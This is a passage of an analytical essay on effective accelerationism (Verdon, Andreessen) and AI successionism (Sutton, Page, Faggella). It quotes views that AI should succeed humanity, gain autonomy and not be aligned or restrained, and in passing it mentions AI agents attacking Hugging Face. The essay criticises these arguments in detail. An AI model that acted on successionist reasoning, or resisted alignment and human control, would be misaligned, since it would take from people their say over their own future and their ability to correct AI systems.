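6. No central authority can steer a system this complex, and attempts to do so reduce the variety it needs in order to adapt. (Economics.)
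7. People should therefore let the system adapt by itself, and help to speed it towards the technocapital singularity. (Values.)
8. In doing so they follow the "will of the universe", which leans towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. (Values, stated as physics.)
9. It does not matter whether intelligence is biological. To reach the stars, it will have to move into other materials. (Values, with an engineering forecast.)

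Most of the practical advice depends on step 6. Verdon and bayeslord argue that regulators see only part of what is happening and have to use models simple enough for people to understand. They add that information degrades on its way to the top, and that anyone who corrupts the top controls everything below it. These are good arguments against planning a whole economy, and Hayek made some of them. They are weaker against a rule that forbids one thing, such as a ban on lead in petrol, which a government can impose without a model of civilisation.

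The case for variety rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that selection raises average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of the creatures in an asexual population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, for an average of two. In the next generation, three quarters are of the more fertile kind, so the average rises to 2.5. If every creature had left two offspring, selection could not have raised the average.

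Fitness in this theorem means number of offspring. The nearest equivalent for a company is growth, and a company can grow by selling insulin or slot machines. Selection also requires survivors, so favoring variety is a poor rule for experiments that could kill everyone. Hsu made a version of this point to Verdon, suggesting that worried people would accept as much variance as possible if they could first cut the risk of disaster. Verdon replied that disruptive inventions come from the same rare extremes as disasters, so nobody can cut that risk and keep the inventions. He is right about some inventions, since a laboratory that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus. But a theorem about variance can't settle whether a particular rule would stop the virus without stopping the vaccine, because that depends on the rule.

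In a footnote, the authors praise Balaji Srinivasan's idea of network states, communities that form online and compete for members under different laws. By their own reasoning, a community that chose to go slowly on AI would be a useful experiment too.

### The missing premise

The authors move from description to instruction at step 7, where they write that one goal of e/acc is to help the adaptive process accelerate. They do not explain why anyone should, so "having faith" in the process, as they describe e/acc elsewhere, is an accurate phrase. They later write that "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", it is a mistake to stay attached to the human form. A reader who seeks something else, such as a good life for her children, has no reason yet to agree.

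One reader made the objection with an analogy in a comment beneath the notes. A doctor could treat your mother's cancer but declines because, he says, it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle, and his explanation may be correct, but it doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

Verdon and bayeslord could make a better argument from the survival of life, which most people would accept is good. They call life a "very special state of matter" and say that sustaining it will require energy from beyond the solar system. But that goal supports whatever pace makes survival most likely, which may not be the fastest. Many people who share the goal also assume that "life" includes people.

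### How Verdon's account has changed

Fortune (2023) reported that Verdon and others in the movement regarded pursuing technological progress, almost regardless of the consequences, as the only ethically justifiable course. Verdon also defended billionaires as "proof-of-stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrency systems in which people who hold more coins have more say. Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) opened with a boast from his Beff Jezos account that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", but the interview was about decentralisation and whether citizens should have a right to AI like the American right to bear arms.

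By 2026, Verdon's main worry was the concentration of power. He debated it with Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), posted by Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin's alternative, *d/acc*, means accelerating more carefully so that nobody gains too much power and people do not lose control. Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a wide gap between those who have the best AI and those who do not, and he wants open-source models to narrow it. A reader could share this human political concern without accepting any of the thermodynamics.

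His measure of progress has changed as well. The notes emphasise turning free energy into entropy, which a forest fire does very well. Verdon now talks more about *persistence*, meaning how long a system can keep itself going. He borrows from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things survive by predicting their surroundings, and he says he is preparing papers with people from Friston's lab. For a whole civilisation he uses the *Kardashev scale*, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. In Carl Sagan's version of the scale,

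K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives about 0.73, and doubling that would add 0.03. Verdon advises young people to choose whatever work would do most to raise the number.

He presents this as more objective than maximising pleasure and reducing pain, which he thinks leads to slot machines and drugs. He regards pleasure and pain as only noisy signals of whether we are likely to survive, so he thinks we should aim at survival directly. Many philosophers share his dislike of drugged contentment, but that is not a reason to pursue energy instead. A civilisation that endured for a million years in misery would score well on his scale. He also counts only energy that goes towards "sustenance and growth", so someone has to judge which uses qualify.

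His view of human beings has softened since 2022, when he called himself a post-humanist and wanted to speed up the move out of biology. He now says that the biological substrate is "totally underexplored", that AI could help people engineer longer lives and better brains, and that humans and machines should live in symbiosis. He expects altered humans, hybrids and independent machines to exist side by side.

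Verdon's language about destiny has become stronger. He told Hsu that the arrow of progress is tied to the second law of thermodynamics and is therefore "inevitable", and that climbing the Kardashev scale "is our destiny". Yet when Hsu asked what would happen if the doomers won, Verdon described a world government that bans rival AIs, manipulates its citizens and stifles progress until an asteroid wipes everyone out. If that could happen, progress is not inevitable. He could say that it is inevitable somewhere in the universe, but then it would not depend on his winning the argument.

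His slogan "accelerate or die" is a warning that people and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't, so anyone who wants a place in the future should speed up. This is a reason for each competitor to hurry, but it doesn't show that the race is good. A general could accept the same argument about an arms race and still wish that nobody had started it.

Verdon is now both friendlier and ruder towards his opponents. He came to Berkeley hoping for a "synthesis" with them, and called Amodei "a good person". When Hsu said that most doomers mean well, Verdon answered "Most." He thinks the others are "parasites" who exploit people's kindness to gain power. He also called doomerism a "hyperstitious mind virus", arguing that people who dwell on a disaster help to bring it about. His best example is a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and then leaks one. But studying disasters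 can also prevent them, as when engineers learn from bridge collapses how to build safer bridges.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), contains almost no cosmology. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that he wrote it because he thought the world was "hysterically freaking out" about AI. In the essay, he promises every child a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and expects faster growth, new medicines and less bloody wars. He concludes that people have a "moral obligation" to themselves and to later generations to develop AI and spread it. He bases this duty claim entirely on benefits to people.

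Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into two groups, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. During Prohibition in America, *Baptists* sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while *bootleggers* made fortunes selling it illegally. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms after 2008, which left the biggest banks bigger.

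This is a reasonable worry, since a large company can afford a licensing scheme that would put a small one out of business. But Andreessen also says that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, a doctor whose university pays her to study smoking is a bootlegger too. He treats paid critics as corrupt and unpaid ones as naive, which ignores the possibility that a critic is right. He does not apply the test to himself, although his firm profits when AI companies grow.

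The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, followed a link that was supposed to show people being paid to attack AI. He found Stanford researchers who had looked into AI's possible benefits and dangers and reported many benefits and some causes for concern. Jacobs called Andreessen's description a lie. It was certainly misleading, though it may have been careless rather than deliberate.

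Andreessen says that attacking motives is not enough, and he answers five fears. He dismisses the fears that AI will kill us, ruin society, take our jobs or worsen inequality. He accepts that it will help bad people do bad things, and proposes using existing laws and defensive AI against them.

Andreessen answers the fear of extinction by saying that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Jacobs noticed that the same essay describes AI tutors as infinitely compassionate. Andreessen could reply that a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything, but it can also behave dangerously without feeling anything or being alive, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

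Andreessen then questions the Baptists' motives, which he says he would not normally do, and calls AI risk a "cult". He asks them what evidence would prove them wrong. That is a fair question, and Verdon and bayeslord should answer it too. His text on a16z's site ends by warning that the greatest risk is China dominating AI, and by praising AI engineers, who he says are being painted as "reckless villains" by fearmongers. He clearly understands that it is unfair to call people villains for their view of a technology, and the same applies to people who worry about AI.

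### The techno-capital machine

Four months later, on 16 October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) widened the argument from AI to technology as a whole. It has fifteen short parts, running from "Lies" and "Truth" through markets, intelligence, energy and abundance to "The Enemy", and closes with a list of 56 "patron saints". The words "We believe" occur more than a hundred times.

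The economic argument starts from the claim that societies "grow or die". On this view, growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and only technology remains because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Markets are the best way to find new technology because they use knowledge that no planner has. Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic", citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else.

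The *techno-capital machine*, as Andreessen describes it, is Land's feedback loop with customers put back in. Technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend. Their spending creates demand for new products, and meeting that demand creates jobs. Land expected the process to discard us, but Andreessen writes, "It serves us." The history he cites partly supports him, since the last three centuries of growth did make ordinary people far richer. But people were the workers and owners as well as the customers throughout that time, so we can't tell from this history what happens once machines do most of the work.

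He defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is fulfilled. A law of nature would hold without such an effort, so he must mean a trend that he wants to continue.

He would raise everyone in the world to America's energy use per person, about 9 kilowatts, and then multiply that by a thousand. Eight billion people would then use some 72,000 terawatts, equal to around 40 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He expects our descendants to live among the stars, and most of that energy would have to be used there, because nearly all of it would end up as heat.

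### Enemies who are "not bad people"

"We have enemies," Andreessen writes, and describes them as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He blames a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" conducted under names that include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. His enemies also include stagnation, socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies, censorship, the precautionary principle and Nietzsche's Last Man, who is too comfortable to want anything great.

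Most of the enemies Andreessen lists are ideas or conditions, and several have few defenders. A supporter of AI regulation could oppose monopolies and corruption just as strongly as he does. But other entries describe people and what they want. Andreessen says that experts are "playing God with everyone else's lives", and he defines deceleration and de-growth as a wish, fashionable among elites, for fewer people and "more suffering and death". Someone who wants more suffering and death is a bad person, so this entry contradicts his opening disclaimer that the enemies are not bad people.

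In his manifesto, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The claim that delay kills depends on estimates he does not give, and murder also requires intent. The 404 Media headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* broadens his claim, which is about slowing AI and would not cover a safety rule that caused no delay.

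Near the end, he says his opponents are "captured" by bad ideas and suffer from *ressentiment*, a deep bitterness that gives them mistaken values. He thinks techno-optimists must help them out of their pain. This is kinder than calling them murderers, but it still explains their disagreement without considering that they might have reasons for it. A critic who explained techno-optimism as a symptom of greed would make the same mistake.

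### Criticism and replies

The day after the manifesto appeared, Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected its claims to be neither political nor utopian. Meyer is clearly right that it is political, since it names socialism and statism as enemies. The charge of utopianism is harder to judge. Andreessen believes that technology can solve every *material* problem, and in June he had imagined "a material utopia". But he leaves religion and politics for people to settle once they are rich, so he does not claim that abundance will end every social evil.

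A writer in Tech Policy Press objected that techno-optimism had been Silicon Valley's dominant creed for thirty years, and that legislators had grown more critical of the companies in Andreessen's portfolio because they had been paying attention to them. This objection is stronger against his story of a long demoralisation campaign than against his economics. The statistician Nate Silver was more sympathetic. He counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84 per cent of them, but did not accept accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival.

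Other critics focused on the people Andreessen cites. He adapts a passage from the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who later helped write the Fascist Manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology", and lists him as a patron saint. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol and a character from a novel, so it is a poor guide to Andreessen's politics. Verdon's pseudonym comes first because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters.

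Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions on their firm's podcast that October, but when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a list of counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. The firm posted the podcast episode again in January 2026, so the two men have presumably not changed their minds.

Verdon has been more willing to debate. In Hsu's interview, he compared people who complain that he does not put human beings first to people shouting at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre. The comparison fails because anyone with a telescope could confirm Galileo's claim about where the planets are, but no observation can show how much a human life should matter to other humans.

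### Abundance for people, or more intelligence

Verdon makes the destiny claim. In the notes, he and bayeslord present it as a matter of probability, a "bias" towards smarter civilisations. By 2026 he was calling progress inevitable. Andreessen talks of an upward spiral that never ends, but he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined". His June essay promises great things from AI "if we let it", and he fears that people will throw that good future away.

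Both men hold the duty claim, but they differ over what the duty is owed to. Andreessen thinks we owe it to living and future people. Jones (2023) highlighted Andreessen's hope for a population of 50 billion or more, which he thinks material abundance could support. In the notes, the duty is to help life and intelligence grow in whatever form spreads best. Suppose that in a thousand years machines have surrounded the sun with collectors and are setting out for other stars, and the last human died centuries ago. This would be a success by the standard of the notes but a catastrophe by Andreessen's, because the machines were supposed to work for us.

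Andreessen expresses love for humanity, but he describes critics more harshly than the notes do. The notes require no loyalty to the human form and treat critics as merely mistaken, whereas he writes of enemies and murder. This may be partly because his argument is about saving people, so anyone who stands in the way appears to be letting them die. Verdon's talk of parasites came later, along with his fear that a few people would seize control of AI.

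The two remain allies because both now want few restrictions on AI and plenty of competition to build it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* found e/acc clearer about what it opposes, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than about what it supports. Investors and founders can put "e/acc" after their names without deciding whether the machines are meant to serve humanity or succeed it.

Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to people who accept that intelligence is rising but want the "ape body" to remain in charge, and for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution favours creatures that want their own kind to continue, but he thought they should step outside the game and look at it as a whole. He wants a morality that is neutral between flesh and silicon. He said that people talk a great deal about aligning machines with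 human wishes, and that he is also interested in how to align people and their culture with the persistence of machines.

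## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

Verdon expects humans and machines to share the future, but others think AI should replace humanity. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel of Vox calls them AI successionists. They regard AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it is wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values. They would hand the world over to AI even if humans went extinct as a result.

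This is the destiny claim at its strongest, because successionists add that the destination is good and that humans need not be there.

### Richard Sutton's four steps

The most eminent person to argue for succession is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In July 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence" (a phrase of Moravec's), and that we should not resist. Two weeks earlier he had told a conference in Toronto that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents their autonomy one day, as Rifat reported in *What is the future of AI alignment?*

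Sutton set out his reasoning more fully in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

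He concludes that power will pass to AIs or to AI-augmented humans. He adds that some versions of this would be good and others bad.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are less certain than either man allows. The first is doubtful because a divided world can sometimes impose a particular restriction, as when countries that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth is doubtful because the cleverest people rarely run countries. Sutton could reply, with some force, that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be more like the gap between us and chimpanzees, which have very little say in what happens to them. But his conclusion also covers a world governed by augmented humans, which many people would not call succession.

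These four steps are a forecast. To show that the result is worth welcoming, Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", which he thinks has had four great stages: the formation of stars from dust, then planets, life, and now designed beings. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have intelligent children. He says we will understand designed minds and so be able to improve them, and that they will go on to design others. He thinks we should be proud of starting this.

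Today's AI systems do not fit the description well. Engineers design the training process, but they understand only a little of what goes on inside the trained system, which makes it more like a child than Sutton's contrast suggests. Even if they understood it completely, that would not make it valuable, just as our complete understanding of thermostats does not make them valuable.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase about the universe's point of view in the nineteenth century to make nearly the opposite argument. He meant that, from that point of view, each individual's good counts as much as anyone else's. By that standard, eight billion human lives count in full, however small their part in the history of the universe.

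Sutton was blunter when he told a writer for the Wall Street Journal, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* carries long excerpts from the writer's 2025 essay on researchers untroubled by human extinction. Sutton also said that if we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, our disappearance would be OK. He did not say that we are holding it back, or what would make one universe better than another.

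Sutton describes his opponents as frightened, and sometimes as selfish. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he urged an audience in Edmonton to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He warned Patel against "entitlement", the feeling that humans should always get their way because they were here first. In Shanghai in 2025, he said that certain organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Andreessen makes the same complaint about bootleggers. It is a milder accusation than sabotage, and it applies to Sutton too, because he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from experience, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* notes.

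### Larry Page, Elon Musk and a birthday party

The most famous statement of the view is second-hand. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at one of Musk's birthday parties for preferring humans to future digital beings. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* takes the story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which dates it to 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider version that places it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015. In both, Musk answers, with an expletive, that he is pro-human and likes humanity.

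Neither account comes from Page. Musk has called the insult "the last straw", but the two men quarrelled over hiring as well as philosophy. Thier (2023) reports in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* that Page "refused to hang out" after Musk hired away one of his best people.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, gave a fuller account of Page's position in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to the Wall Street Journal essay, Tegmark describes Page as believing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", that restraining digital minds would therefore be wrong, and that we should let the best minds win. If that is accurate, Page held the destiny claim, thought the outcome good, and regarded people who disagreed as prejudiced.

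### Dan Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn the idea into a programme. In June 2025 he held a party for researchers and philosophers in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The Center for Genetics and Society, which reprinted the opening of Wired's report on the party, quotes his view that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next.

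In his talk there, Faggella said that such a successor must have both consciousness and what he calls *autopoiesis*, the capacity to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value. Neither a machine that did brilliant science without feeling anything nor one that filled the galaxy with identical copies of itself would qualify.

Faggella believes that most of what is valuable in the universe does not exist yet, because no mind has been capable of it. A chimpanzee cannot imagine what it is missing in a string quartet, and he thinks we are probably in the same position. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, adds that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar and still finds the arguments compelling.

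This duty does not require haste. Faggella told the guests that the current race to build AI is reckless, and he told Wired that, if anything, his group wants AI to slow down so that it goes in the right direction. If a bad successor would ruin the future, he has more reason to be careful than someone who only wants to build a better chatbot.

### The argument and the gap in it

Stripped of its cosmic history, the case for succession looks like this:

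1. What gives a life value is the mind that lives it, including what it can feel, understand and create. Species and material do not matter in themselves.
2. AI minds will eventually have far more of these things than human minds can.
3. A future with more of what is valuable is a better future.
4. Therefore it would be better for AI to succeed humanity.

Even if the first three claims are true, the fourth does not follow. They support *adding* AI minds to the universe, but give no reason to remove the human ones. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so a machine civilisation could leave us our planet and its sunlight and lose almost nothing.

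A successionist may answer that minds compete and that the stronger will not leave the weaker alone. Human history gives this some support, but this answer implies that the successors will behave badly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they will be our moral superiors. A better answer is that humans might use their control to hold AI back, so they would have to give up control even if they kept their planet. Succession then becomes a question of who governs, and its supporters don't need to welcome anyone's extinction.

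### Would the successors feel anything?

If the machines are not conscious, then on most views nothing matters to them. Nick Bostrom called a future full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them a Disneyland without children.

The best argument that silicon could be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so your behaviour never changes. If your experience faded along the way, you would go on describing a tomato as bright red while seeing the colour more and more dimly, and you would never notice. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of.

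Not everyone accepts this. According to integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while simulating a brain perfectly. Chalmers's thought experiment, even if it works, applies only to a copy of a brain, and a language model is organised very differently. Asking the model whether it is conscious doesn't help, because it has learned from human writing and can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

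Faggella's condition that the successor must be conscious is therefore the right one, but nobody knows how to check it. That is a strong reason to wait. Let *p* be the chance that the successors are conscious, *V* the value of their future if they are, and *H* the value of a future in which humans stay in charge. Handing over now is worth

pV

on average. Suppose people wait until they have a reliable test, and hand over only if the machines pass. This is worth

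pV + (1 − p)H − D

where *D* is the cost of the delay. Waiting is better whenever (1 − p)H is larger than D. If the machines' future would last ten billion years, with its value spread evenly, a century's delay would cost about a hundred-millionth of it. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that the machines are conscious should then wait, unless their future would be worth more than ten million times ours. Some successionists may think that it would be. They would need to explain where they got the number.

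Consciousness also isn't enough to make an AI successor worth having. A trillion conscious machines could all be miserable, so a worthwhile successor would need to have a good life too.

### Do cleverer minds have better values?

Successionists often assume that a much more intelligent mind would also be morally better. The argument is that if there are truths about right and wrong, better reasoners should find more of them. For example, people who thought hard about slavery helped turn the world against it.

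But a mind can know what is right and not care. A good con man uses his understanding of his victims' feelings to rob them. This is the orthogonality thesis again, and nothing in the case for succession refutes it. The abolition of slavery also owed a great deal to former slaves who could describe it, and a superintelligence would have less need than any slave owner to listen to the people under it.

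Competition selects whatever is good at winning, so Page's idea of letting the best minds win doesn't ensure that the best minds will. The Wall Street Journal writer calls Page's idea a version of "might makes right". Sutton similarly asks why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them and is able to. One possible answer is that the power would let it hurt us.

Patel suggested a more modest approach, which is to treat AI as good parents treat their children. They don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton's question also creates a problem for his own side, because without a shared standard nobody can say that the machines'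 values would be superior.

### The people who are already here

Even if the machines' future would be better in total, it would not follow that anyone may sacrifice the eight billion people alive now to bring it about, any more than a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Someone who considers only total welfare will disagree, and may point out that we accept some deaths in return for large benefits, as when we build motorways. But drivers also benefit from motorways, while the people sacrificed in a succession that ends in extinction would get nothing from it.

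Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is sure to happen. If people's agreement matters, their refusal ought to count too, but it can't if the outcome is already certain. He also said that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. This is true, but it is a reason to give them more say over the future, not to stop worrying about losing what they have.

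He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something else, which leads to conflict. The same is true of building a superintelligence, because the few thousand people working on it would be choosing the future for everyone else. A moratorium would at least leave the choice open.

The hardest version of succession to reject involves no violence. Over several centuries, people choose to have fewer children, machines take over more of the work and governing, and the last humans die old and content. This violates nobody's rights. Anyone who still thinks it is a tragedy has to say that humanity matters beyond the individuals in it. Many people feel this way about a language when its last speaker dies. The feeling is respectable, but it is hard to turn into an argument that would persuade someone who doesn't share it.

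### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Speciesism means giving less weight to a creature's interests simply because it belongs to another species. The psychologist Richard Ryder invented the word in 1970, by analogy with racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that if a dog and a child feel the same amount of pain, the dog's pain is just as bad as the child's.

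This does apply to AI. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it is made of silicon. Someone who knew a machine was in agony and said "who cares, it's only a computer" would be as prejudiced as Page thought Musk was.

But the charge does not support succession. Singer's argument assumes that intelligence does not determine how much a creature's suffering matters, since otherwise we could ignore the pain of dogs and babies. Page and Sutton want power to go to the most intelligent, which replaces one favoured group with another. By Singer's argument, a superintelligence would owe us the same consideration that we owe animals.

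Being loyal to one's own is also different from denying that others count. A mother who saves her own child from a fire before a stranger's is not a bigot, though she would be wrong to push the stranger's child into the flames. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in this way. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, perhaps correctly, that the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought the only question left then would be which side you are on. Musk made a cruder form of the same argument in his reply to Page.

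Successionists can best answer by pointing out that racists have also talked about loyalty to their own kind. So loyalty cannot excuse cruelty, and it would not justify creating conscious machines and enslaving them. But declining to create them wrongs no one, because they do not yet exist. A person can give full weight to the suffering of any AI that exists and still vote against building one that would replace her.

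### Children, heirs or rivals

These arguments rely heavily on calling AIs our children, because people want their children to outlive them and do better than they did. Sutton asked a Wall Street Journal writer whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing something wrong. No parent would, but children start out weak, share nearly all of their nature with their parents, and grow up among adults who can restrain them. If they become dangerous adults, police and prisons serve as something like that button.

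The economist Robin Hanson argues that future AIs are our descendants, and says he means this literally. According to *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the general theory of natural selection counts as a thing's descendant anything that it causes to exist and that resembles it, including in its tendency to cause more of the same. DNA is only one way to produce descendants. Humans have long evolved mainly through culture, so the people we influence are our descendants too, and so in a small way are the novels we write. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them and indulgent towards their descendants. Hanson places future AIs among the descendants because they are inheriting as much of our culture as they can.

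The definition is consistent, but it is too broad to settle a moral question. Hanson admits that a pebble is technically a descendant of the pebble that knocked it along. As one reader replied, people rarely care about descendants as such; they care about particular people they know and about humanity in general. The word "descendant" also fits less well as AI improves, because the machines are living alongside us, whatever they inherited. Hanson says the descendants most worth indulging are those that need our support and do the least harm to our other descendants, and an AI that displaced our grandchildren would not meet that standard.

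Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as part of humanity. Patel answered that calling them human would not reassure him, because the Nazis were human too and he would not want to hand power to a generation of them.

Some people hope to avoid the choice by becoming machines themselves. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many who reject succession still want "posthumans" to replace our species, so long as these are transformed versions of us, perhaps with uploaded minds. Torres counts this as extinction too, but that depends on what the word means. If everyone chose to upload, the species would be gone, but they would have died only if their copies were very good likenesses rather than the same people. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and people would need the answer before uploading.

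### Wanting it, expecting it and setting terms

Critics often group these people together, but wanting succession, predicting it and accepting it on conditions are different positions.

The investor Peter Thiel hesitated in a 2025 interview when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually answered "Yes" and went on to say that he wants people to be able to transform their whole bodies (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). The hesitation was startling, but it doesn't show that he wants AI to take over.

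Altman is another doubtful case. In a 2017 blog post he guessed that humans would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* infers that his utopia would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. Altman did say that he would love to have his brain uploaded, but the forms of merging he listed also included becoming close friends with a chatbot, which would not require humanity to disappear.

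Musk appears to have moved in the other direction. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and the reaction of AI researcher Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say what would happen to humans afterwards, but the post is surprising from a man who reportedly lost a friend by defending humanity.

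Others expect succession without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who told her that a benevolent AI would end up ruling us permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now. His greatest fear was that everyone would die. He did not denounce anyone. Teslo found similar resignation common in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks.

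Others would accept a successor on strict terms. Faggella interviews many of them on his podcast, and the episode titles show how much their views differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's is *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*. That condition is much more demanding than Faggella's two traits, since a conscious and endlessly creative machine might care about none of the things we care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's is *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, which suggests a whole society rather than a single machine. *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, emphasizes the very long term.

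Faggella's test is that "you" would gladly prefer the successor to be in charge. He doesn't say how many people have to agree. One enthusiast's preference is not enough, and requiring everyone to agree would probably rule out succession permanently.

The harshest language about opponents in this debate comes second-hand or from outside. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the Wall Street Journal that some AI researchers think people who favour humans are "infested with a reprehensible mind virus", and that having children makes it worse. This is Lanier's summary, and he names nobody. On the other side, a Slashdot commenter accused AI's builders of sabotage, calling the researchers "traitors to their own species". Shapiro says the socially accepted response to successionists is to call them delusional or mentally ill, and he thinks their arguments deserve a better response.

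Faggella's events have been more polite. At a second symposium, in New York in September 2025, former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI could simply remain a tool for humans. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

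## Does physics support the claim of destiny?

Sutton and Verdon both want people to look at humanity from the standpoint of the universe, but Verdon also claims that physics shows where the universe is going. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord base their claim of a "thermodynamic bias" towards smarter civilisations on a theorem by the chemist Gavin Crooks and on Jeremy England's work on living matter, and much of their case for free markets on Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. These results are respectable, but none of them is about intelligence.

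### What Crooks proved

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how widely energy has spread out, and according to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls. This is true for all practical purposes of anything large enough to see. Among a handful of molecules, entropy occasionally falls, and in 1999 Crooks worked out how rarely this happens in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*.

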